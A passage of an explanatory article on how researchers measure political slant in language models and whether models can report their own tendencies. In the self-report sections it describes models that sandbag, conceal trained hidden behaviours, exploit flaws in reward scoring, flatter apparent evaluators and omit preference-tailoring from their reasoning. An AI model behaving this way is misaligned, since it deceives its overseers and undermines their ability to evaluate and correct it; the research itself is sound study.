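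OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

### When the grader shares the slant

Both companies used one of their own models to grade the answers in their tests. If the grader has the same slant as the model under test, it may rate a one-sided answer as balanced. The experiment with Cornell's athletes found a similar problem in people, who trusted the judgement of someone on their own side more than an opponent's.

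Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. It agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of individual judgements of even-handedness and with GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other on 85%. The scores that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave to the six models had a correlation of 0.86.

These figures show that the graders are consistent, but two graders with the same slant will also agree. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs favour the left and both graders overlook the same ten of them. Each reports a score of 90% instead of 80%, and they agree on every pair. A shared slant is plausible because many models from different companies lean the same way on political questionnaires.

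Graders also disagree about what even-handedness requires. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4 in a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5, one of the graders, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Amayuelas and colleagues had judges from three developers grade the same pairs, and the judges rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of them even-handed. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little unless the same judge graded both. The three judges did agree on which topics were least even-handed and which side the answers favoured.

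Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring the difference in slant between two sets of answers instead of the slant of each. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) compares answers given to 160 American ChatGPT users, who asked the same questions in their own accounts just before the November midterms. Each user asked twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without knowing which were personalised. If a model rates every answer half a point too far towards one party, subtracting one set of ratings from the other removes the error.

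In these preliminary results, memory moved the answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The method can detect small shifts between conditions, but it can't show whether ChatGPT's answers are slanted in both conditions. To find that out, researchers need a judge whose own slant they have measured. They could measure it by giving the judge answers that people have deliberately slanted by equal amounts in each direction and checking whether it catches both kinds equally often.

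### Changes of mind that an outsider can predict

Bayes' rule also makes it possible to test for unfair reading without a grader comparing two sides. Before the model in the worked example sees the study, it should expect a high result with a probability of 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18, or about 69%, and a low one with a probability of 31%. A high result would raise its belief to 95% and a low one would reduce it to 47%. The average, weighted by these chances, is

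0.69 × 95% + 0.31 × 47% ≈ 80%

Apart from slight rounding, this is where the model started. The same is true for any starting belief and any study. Fair readers often change their minds, but they can't expect to move in a particular direction, because if they could, they should already have moved. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to test whether language models talk themselves further into what they already think. They fitted a straight line to many changes of belief:

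change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. A fair reader should score zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, which the researchers call *belief entrenchment*.

The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The questions came from forecasting sites, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and estimated, from 0 to 1, how strongly that reasoning favoured one answer at each step. On small samples, its estimates correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators.

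When models reasoned in a chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the forum's value-laden questions. A score of 0.103 means that when a model's belief is ten points higher, it tends to move about one point further upward at the next step, and an answer may contain many steps. Telling models to think critically barely lowered the average, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated each other about a forecast, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

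A positive score doesn't always indicate unfair reasoning. A model might begin cautiously, saying 60% on questions where the answer turns out to be yes 75% of the time, and then reason its way to 75%. Its change of mind would be predictable but correct. A partial reply from He and colleagues is that forecasts were less accurate in the set-ups with scores further from zero. They did not establish this for the paper decisions. Three of the six models had negative scores there when told to stick to their initial beliefs, the opposite of what the instruction should have produced.

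A fair reader can also fail the test because of a bad starting belief. If the multiplier in the worked example is really below 1, high results will turn up only 18% of the time, and the model's belief will fall from 80% to an average of about 55%. The model reads each study correctly, but someone who knows that it started overconfident can predict the fall.

The score's largest limitation as a measure of slant is that it leaves out the constant. The table below shows the average final beliefs of three imaginary readers on questions worded so that a higher probability always favours government intervention.

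| Starting belief | Fair reader | Entrenched reader | Reader slanted towards intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 14% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% | 85% |
| Martingale Score | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Average change | 0 | 0 | +5 points |

The entrenched reader favours whatever it already believes, on either side, while the slanted reader always shifts its beliefs in the same direction and has a Martingale Score of zero. To detect that slant, researchers would have to word the questions consistently, as here, and measure the average change in belief. They would also need to show the model new studies between the two measurements, because He and colleagues examined only how beliefs changed during a model's own reasoning.

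### Why a single questionnaire misleads

Much of the evidence that language models lean left comes from political questionnaires, which measure the opinions models state rather than how they handle evidence. Many researchers have used the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object that the test's makers have published little about how they developed it. The test also contains loaded statements and irrelevant ones, such as a claim about astrology.

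Faulborn and colleagues compared the quiz with questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They put each statement to 11 older models in its original form, in a rewording and in a version that took the opposite political side. They then calculated

political bias = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) ÷ 2

where net agreement is the share of statements a model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, so a habit of saying yes doesn't look like a political view. Instruction-tuned models generally leaned left on this measure too, but the Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of some models, such as GPT-3.5.

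Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking, and a better questionnaire can't remove that influence. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* reports six models' answers to 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With a plain prompt, the answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77% of the questions. That share rose to 85 to 93% when the person asking claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and fell to 14 to 43% when they claimed to be a conservative Republican.

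The researchers suspected that the models were treating the plain prompt as coming from someone on the left. For 30 of the questions, they asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time for the plain prompt, 87% for the progressive one and 19% for the conservative one. When asked to describe the person behind the plain prompt, they usually named a researcher, pollster or academic.

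This suggests that some of the left lean in earlier studies came from models tailoring their answers to please the tester. But the prompt for the conservative condition began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could take as a request to answer like a conservative. If so, part of the shift came from following instructions. The models' accounts of what the person wanted are also self-reports, and may not describe what determined their answers.

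The measured slant also depends on the test. Barmettler gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions, and they generally agreed less with parties further to the right. When eight leading models voted on 48 real referendums, using the government's summaries, most agreed best with parties in the centre. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals about equally often, which looks more like a tendency to reject change than a political slant.

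Memory may have affected these votes. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision in 47 of the 48 referendums, held between 2021 and 2026, so it may have known many of the results. The questionnaire offered four possible answers and the referendums only two, which could account for some of the drop in agreement with the left.

Writing tasks gave similar results in Sweden. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 political issues. Most models took positions near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, especially on migration, crime and gender.

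A model can have strong views on individual issues and still look moderate overall. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. The same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another, so its average looked moderate. Similarly, if a model overstated the benefits of public spending and understated those of financial regulation, an overall score for economics would show no slant. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because they think there is no clear definition of political neutrality to measure it against.

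The language of the prompt can also change a model's position. Across the four languages of the Swiss referendums, the consistency of the models Barmettler tested ranged from 50% for Mistral's model to 98% for GPT-5.4. Amayuelas and colleagues asked each model, in 16 languages, for texts that were in favour of a topic, against it or neutral. Software then placed the neutral texts on a line between the other two kinds. Of the consistent variation in where they fell, 62% was related to the language of the prompt and only 12% to the choice of model. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so researchers can't correct for the effect of language with a single adjustment.

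One model translated all the prompts, and a different translation might have given different results. To estimate how much word choice matters, the researchers compared near-synonyms within a language, such as "about" and "regarding". Switching between these moved the neutral texts by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model.

The consistent variation was also only 12% of the total. The other 88% was variation among texts by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, and it did not shrink when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' output. Most of it therefore came from the prompts, which asked for different kinds of text and emphasised different aspects of the topic. A researcher who asks about the 2009 stimulus using only one wording could easily mistake the effect of that wording for the model's slant.

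## Asking a model to describe its own tendencies

Researchers who have measured a model's slant can ask the model to describe that slant's subject, direction and size. Questionnaires on the bias blind spot look like an obvious starting point.

In *What social stratifications in bias blind spot can tell us* (*Scientific Reports*, August 2025), Bentley, Evans and Naughtin compared how language models and people rated others of different social standing. The ratings were more negative for people with less education, less money or lower social status, and this pattern was significantly stronger in the models. The human participants were also less aware of the likelihood of this bias in AI than in themselves.

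These findings show a bias in how models rate people, but not whether a model could have described that bias. A rating scale alone can't establish this, as the example of Ana, Ben and Carla showed. Researchers need to know what a model's tendency is before they ask the model to describe it, and one way is to create the tendency themselves.

### Implanting a known tendency

*Fine-tuning* a model means training it further, often on a small set of examples. If every example answer is the riskier of two options, the model learns to take risks, even if no example mentions risk. Researchers can then open a new conversation and ask the model whether it tends to take risks. Its earlier choices are not in the context window, so it can't work out the answer by rereading them.

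Betley and colleagues (2025) used this method with broad tendencies, such as seeking or avoiding risk. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models described these tendencies with significant accuracy. The tendencies were new, so the models could not have been repeating something they had read about themselves. But *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this untrained ability unreliable, since models can describe such behaviour only some of the time. "Risk-seeking" is also a coarse description, and a model that guessed between seeking and avoiding risk would be right half the time.

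Plunkett and colleagues asked for numbers instead. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condominiums. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The character chose whichever option had the higher score:

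score = sum of (weight × value) over the five attributes

Suppose Macbeth's weights are +60 for natural light and −80 for ceiling height, and ignore the other three attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, one condominium has values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for height, so it scores 54 − 64 = −10. Another has values of 0.3 and 0.1, so it scores 18 − 8 = +10. Macbeth chooses the second, although it is darker and has lower ceilings. Most buyers would choose the first, so common sense doesn't help in guessing his weights.

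The researchers fine-tuned 2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples never mentioned the weights. To check that the training had worked, they had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights behind them. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each attribute, and averaged ten answers per character. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the fine-tuning, the models scored only 0.10 and −0.01 on the same task, so the reports were more than informed guesses.

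A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so they could still be quite wrong about individual attributes. Correlation also fails to reflect some errors of size. If the true weights were 80, −40 and 20 and a model reported 40, −20 and 10, the correlation would be perfect even though every figure was half the true value. A model that described its slant on the fiscal multiplier in this way would report the right direction but only half the size, and a correction based on its report would be too small.

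The models were also speaking for fictional characters. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o probably had no description of how Macbeth shops for a home, but a model may well have learned a description of how an AI assistant handles politics. The fine-tuning may also have taught the models a description of each character along with the character's preferences, which would let them answer correctly without examining how they choose.

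### Training models to report on themselves

Plunkett and colleagues next tried to improve the reports. They fine-tuned the models on correct statements of the weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. Accuracy rose to about 0.75. The highest figure they cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

They also tested preferences that nobody had implanted. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would choose, and had to rely on whatever they already assumed about each one. The table shows the correlations between reported and actual weights.

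| Preferences | Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted | Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Implanted | After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implanted | After training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native | Before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native | After training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The training therefore carried over to native preferences, helping about as much as it had with implanted ones. But native preferences are easier to guess. Any model might suppose that a poor man prefers cheap cereal, and it would often be right about other models' choices as well as its own. The improvement could partly reflect better guessing, or a better sense of how to express a preference as a number. Plunkett and colleagues also tested only choices between options with listed attributes, not whether the training would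 help a model describe a different kind of process, such as weighing conflicting studies.

Shenoy and colleagues trained models to describe a much wider range of behaviour. Their *introspection adapter* is a small set of extra weights that researchers attach to a model to make it report what it has learned. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter across the copies, so that attaching it made each copy describe its own behaviour. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

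The main test used 56 models from AuditBench, a collection in which each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and has learned not to admit it. One of these behaviours, subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, resembles a slant. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter also produced some correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 models. Both measures are generous, because a user who asks once gets one answer and doesn't know whether it is correct.

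A model can also describe its habits without identifying what they have in common. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model with 52 known habits, all of which exploited flaws in the software that scores answers during training. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and two without it. Even with the adapter, it never stated the underlying aim of getting a high score. A model with an economic slant might similarly report that it distrusts comparisons between states, but not that it usually distrusts whichever method gives a large multiplier.

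False reports are a serious problem. Two of the models were *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below their ability in tests). With an adapter attached, 33.0% of their answers reported some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from similar models that were not sandbagging. If these rates held generally and one model in ten were sandbagging, only about 19% of such reports would come from a sandbagging model. If half were, the figure would be 68%. A single report is therefore weak evidence, though researchers can reduce the problem by asking many times and comparing rates, as Shenoy and colleagues did.

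An adapter's reports also depend on the examples used to train it. Adding models with harmless roles, such as a safety-focused medical expert, to its training cut the rate of correct reports of harmful behaviour in one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. When Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to the original Llama model, many of the behaviours it described were invented, based on the adapter's training examples.

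### From implanted tendencies to ordinary slants

Fine-tuning pushes a model in one direction with a concentrated set of examples. A slant on fiscal policy would more likely come from a huge mixture of texts, many of them on opposite sides, followed by post-training for other purposes. A model might be able to describe a tendency produced by fine-tuning but not a slant that arose this way.

Shenoy and colleagues usually trained the adapter on copies of an ordinary model and then used it on a model with a new behaviour. With the adapter, models reported two such behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers. When the researchers instead started from models that already had these behaviours, so that every training copy had them too, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. The adapter still helped, since without one the models never reported either behaviour. It may have learned to look for what made each copy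 different, and all the copies would share a slant from ordinary training. Even these behaviours came from fine-tuning, so reports of a slant from pre-training could be rarer still.

The adapters can be very small, which may be a reason for optimism. On Qwen3-14B, one of the simplest versions achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the model already contains the relevant information and that a small adjustment is enough to bring it out in the model's answers. But larger models did not report it more often without an adapter. Across three Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, accuracy without an adapter stayed below 10%, while accuracy with one rose from 37.7% to 77.3%.

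Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied tendencies that nobody had implanted. They asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software and to name the factor that mattered most. The policies, for example, were rated low, medium or high on effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each factor from its choices on 400 problems, then applied these weights to 100 new problems.

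The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, so the models were choosing fairly regularly. But the factor a model named was the most important one, according to the weights, only 61.0% of the time. This match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini in reasoning mode on policies.

Some mismatches were near ties, in which two factors mattered almost equally. The model and the estimate disagreed in 42.0% of the closest quarter of cases and 11.0% of the clearest quarter. To see which was right when they disagreed, Freedman and Toni removed one factor at a time in 314 such cases. Removing the factor inferred from behaviour changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the factor the model had named changed it in 36.0%. The estimate was usually the better guide, though the named factor often had some influence.

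Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a fresh conversation, to score the importance of the four factors without making a choice. The highest-scoring factor matched the inferred one 61.3% of the time. On average, therefore, a model that had just made a choice explained it no more accurately than a fresh copy given the same options.

These experiments test whether a model can identify which of its own tendencies are strongest. A user comparing two models would instead want to know whether the one that reports more slant is actually more slanted. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) investigated the equivalent question for other traits. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits typical of AI models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models 30 times. The answers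 grouped into five traits, including guardedness and verbosity. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests.

On average, the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at 0.09. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them was not the main reason for the low average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though with 25 models even this could be due to chance. For guardedness, the trait with the most reliable ratings, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded.

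Other studies have also found only weak links between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested four personality traits in 25 models, using scenarios that closely matched the questionnaire, but self-reports still often failed to predict how the models ranked. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' stated values correlated with their choices in scenarios at 0.3, slightly below the 0.4 found in people.

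The weaker results for ordinary tendencies do not prove that models know less about them. A researcher who implants a tendency knows what to look for, while one who studies an ordinary tendency has to estimate it, and any error in the estimate makes the self-report look less accurate. Even after Contreras corrected for unreliable ratings, though, four of the five correlations remained close to zero. His models also answered as themselves, whereas those in Plunkett and colleagues' experiments answered for characters, and that difference may matter as much as whether the tendency was implanted.

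### Stock self-descriptions

Post-training may teach a model how to talk about itself without making its behaviour match. If training examples repeatedly describe an assistant as helpful, careful and balanced, the model can learn this as a fact about assistants and repeat it however it behaves. Contreras suggests that this "helpful assistant" self-presentation explains his results. The trait he calls responsiveness drew on 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour he asked about, which suggests the models were partly answering one broad question about whether they were good assistants.

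Models may also adjust their answers when a question looks like a test. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 leaned towards socially desirable traits when they inferred they were being evaluated. The effect was larger in more recent models. A question about political slant is easy to recognise as a test, and the desirable answer is obvious.

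A model's stock description of its own tendencies is not evidence of how it behaves, and neither is a general admission such as "I may be biased". The description can still be accurate, especially if a developer trained the model both to give it and to behave accordingly.

Checking a model's self-description against other models' ratings may not reveal that it is inaccurate. Contreras had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the same kinds of behaviour as the human raters. On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated with these models' ratings at 0.53 but with the human ratings at only 0.18, so AI judges alone would have made the self-reports look fairly accurate. The difference was statistically significant in a single test, but Contreras treats it as suggestive because 25 models is a small sample. One possible explanation is that the judges have learned the same idea of a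 good assistant as the models they judge.

### How the wording changes the answer

A small change in a question can move models from almost always admitting bias to almost always denying it. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a self-published experiment, gave 30 estimation problems, each with a misleading figure, to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One prompt mentioned an estimate of 54 million for the population of Senegal, which is really about 18 million. The models gave an estimate and listed anything in the prompt that *could* bias it. They named the misleading figure in almost every answer.

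Yet the misleading figure rarely had much effect. In 52 of the 60 combinations of model and problem, it did not move the model's typical estimate towards itself by as much as 15%. The models listed it just as readily in those cases. They were right that a misleading figure could bias an estimate, but their answers did not show whether it had.

The experimenter then asked for only the elements that had *actually changed* the estimate. The models now named the figure in 8.9% of answers when they listed influences first, and 5.0% when they gave the estimate first. Part of the drop may come from stricter scoring, since an answer now counted only if it claimed that the figure had really influenced the estimate.

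The new wording made the reports more informative. The models named the figure in about 10 of the 24 answers that had moved at least 15% towards it (41.7%), and in about 15 of the 336 that had not (4.5%). Some of the apparent false alarms in the second group may have correctly reported smaller shifts, and some of the 24 answers may have moved by chance, because the models' answers vary even when the prompt stays the same.

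Asking about influences also changed the estimates. When the prompt asked only for a number, the figure moved the typical estimate by at least 15% in 13.3% of the combinations. When the prompt also asked for a list of influences, that share fell to 8.3% or 6.7%, depending on the order. Researchers who ask about slant in the same conversation as the test may therefore reduce the slant they are trying to measure. They should measure slant and ask about it in separate conversations.

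The question "Could your training bias your view of the 2009 stimulus?" has the same correct answer for every language model. A better question describes a task and asks the model to predict its own result: "If you rated the same study of government spending twice, once with a multiplier of 0.35 and once with 1.35, which version would you rate as more reliable, and by how many points out of 100?" The prediction can be wrong in either direction, and researchers can check it against the model's actual ratings.

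One well-worded question is still not enough to establish a model's tendencies. Contreras asked 25 models about the same kinds of behaviour using both direct statements to agree or disagree with and short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. If a model reports a slant towards government spending in one format and against it in another, neither report deserves much confidence.

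### Stated and measured political lean

No published study appears to have asked models for the direction and size of their own political or economic slant and compared the answers with a measurement. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* comes closest, contrasting ChatGPT's claim to have no political views with earlier findings that it leans left. But that claim is a general denial, with no direction or size for researchers to check. The paper also cites research by Westfield and colleagues in which users perceived a leftward slant in various models' answers.

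The denial may also be right about some tasks and wrong about others. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model answered 84 open-ended prompts with neutral text covering several perspectives. It argues that the left lean in earlier studies may come from questionnaires that force a model to agree or disagree. A model that says it presents several views could therefore be right about its open-ended answers even if its questionnaire answers lean left. Researchers need to ask the model about the same task that they measured.

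A direct comparison would be easier with a model that had been deliberately given an economic slant. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers. The answers were academic in tone and factually defensible, and the instructions for writing them ruled out mention of parties or politicians. Training on the right-leaning answers still moved the model to the right on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and training on the left-leaning answers moved it to the left.

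Researchers could ask all three versions, in fresh conversations, how their answers differ from those of the original GPT-4.1. If all three gave the same reply, they would be repeating a stock description. If the right-leaning and left-leaning versions each named the correct direction, their descriptions would reflect the implanted slant. Asking about criminal justice would be a harder test, because a model might describe the economics it had just learned without recognising how much its answers on other topics had changed.

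"I lean right" would be an incomplete self-description for these models. On prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, scored from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (the maximum), the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 and the right-leaning version scored 0.28. On prompts designed to draw out hard-left views, the scores were 0.11 and 0.31. The right-leaning version had moved to the right on most topics, but it had also become more prone to producing extreme content of either kind.

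Graham and colleagues measured the models' political positions, not their slant. Before comparing self-reports with behaviour, researchers would have to give the three versions mirror-image pairs of studies and check that fine-tuning had changed how they judged evidence. If the self-reports then matched the behaviour, that would show that a model can describe a slant it acquired from 200 consistent examples. To learn whether models can describe the slants they acquire in ordinary training, researchers would need to put the same questions to unmodified models whose measured slants differ.

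## Checking whether a model notices slant in a particular answer

A model that describes its general tendencies badly might still notice slant in one of its answers, because it can reread the answer in its context window. People who search their own thoughts for bias usually find none, but a chain of thought is text that both the model and its users can inspect. How much inspecting it helps depends on whether it contains the real reasons for the answer.

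### What a chain of thought leaves out

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reports the factors that shaped the answer. To test this, they usually add something irrelevant to the prompt, such as a hint that one option is correct. They then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

Early models often failed to notice slant in their own answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which the order of the answer options pulled GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers. The models' explanations never mentioned the order, and when the favoured answer was wrong, they gave detailed arguments for it. *Reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, give more faithful explanations but still leave a lot out. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites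 a 2025 study of how often these models acknowledged relying on a hint. In many of its tests, they did so less than 20% of the time.

Such rates vary with the questions, the hints and the grading. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% overall in the 2025 study. It also found that GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in none of its answers, so someone who read only the answers would have seen no sign of the hints. The GPT-OSS-120B figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search.

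In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing political slant than studies that use hints about quiz answers. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. One question concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. It came either in the user's message or through a tool, as if the model had looked it up.

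The answers took the user's side 43 to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. In those cases, every model was less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when it had to infer the user's preference, and also when the preference came through a tool rather than the user's message. Gema and colleagues then told the models to attribute each piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models but widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

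A model that searches a user's emails while researching the 2009 stimulus could therefore adapt its reading to the user's politics and leave little sign of it. Researchers can detect this by removing the emails and asking again, but they can't remove a belief that the model acquired in training in the same way.

An incomplete explanation can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to decide cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their decisions. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation of the first one. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. For example, explanations that raised the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 85% would eliminate a quarter of their errors.

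However, 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men.

The principle sounds neutral, so nobody could have found the problem from the first answer alone. The same test would work for a study of government spending. If a model rejects a high multiplier because "regional comparisons can't show national effects", it should raise the same objection to a low multiplier from the same comparison.

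### Factors that change decisions without a mention

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such cases. They call a bias *unverbalised* if changing a factor shifts the model's decisions in a consistent direction, but the model rarely gives that factor as a reason in its chain of thought. Repeating a fact from the prompt doesn't count as giving a reason, but dismissing it as irrelevant does. "Bias" here means any consistent effect, fair or not.

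The study tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students to university. The procedure has five steps.

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar cases. A language model reads three from each group and suggests factors that might affect decisions, without seeing any of the tested model's answers.
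2. The language model works out how to add each factor to an application and how to remove it. A second model discards factors that can't be changed without changing something else, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.
3. The tested model decides the original applications. The researchers drop any factor that it gives as a reason more than 30% of the time.
4. The tested model decides two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers look at the pairs in which the decision flipped, and again drop any factor that the model gives as a reason in more than 30% of them.
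5. A statistical test checks whether the flips go mostly in one direction.

The test in the last step, *McNemar's test*, ignores pairs in which both decisions are the same. Suppose a model decides 1,000 pairs of loan applications and 50 decisions flip. If the factor had no effect, about 25 would flip each way. A split of 35 to 15 in favour of approval would raise the approval rate by two percentage points, and a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 100 tries. But anyone who tests 50 factors should expect a few to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide that threshold by the number of factors. For 50 factors, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the 35-to-15 split would not pass.

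Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, giving the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than members of the majority religion. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed with the applicant's religion.

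The pair illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that religion changed that decision, because the researchers collected only one decision for each version and a model's answers can vary by chance.

The models did mention many of the factors in their reasoning. On the loan task, QwQ-32B cited 97.0% of the candidate factors as reasons so often that the researchers dropped them. Arcuschin and colleagues report that, among results that didn't count as unverbalised biases, 83% involved a factor the model had mentioned and 17% a factor without a significant effect. The share involving a mentioned factor is lower in their published tables, at 40 of 131 results, but these tables list only factors that at least one model left unmentioned.

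However, a model can mention a factor without admitting that it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographic factors far more than the other models did, but in loan decisions it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The procedure counts this as openness, even if the factor did affect the decision. It also drops frequently mentioned factors before the final test, so some of the factors a model mentioned may have had no effect.

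To check the method, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

To test a model on contested evidence, researchers would vary a study's result, using mirror-image pairs. The 30% rule would then discard the factor they want to study, because a model can hardly discuss a study without mentioning its result. They would instead have to check whether the model gives the result as its reason for trusting or doubting the methods. The equivalent of the loan example would be a model that calls 50 regions "too few for firm conclusions" when the multiplier is 1.35 and "a reasonable sample" when it is 0.35.

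Ratings would also be more informative than yes-or-no decisions, since a slant may lower a model's rating of a study without making the model reject it. Researchers would still have to subtract any gap in ratings that the model's starting belief justifies.

### Reasoning that claims to be unbiased

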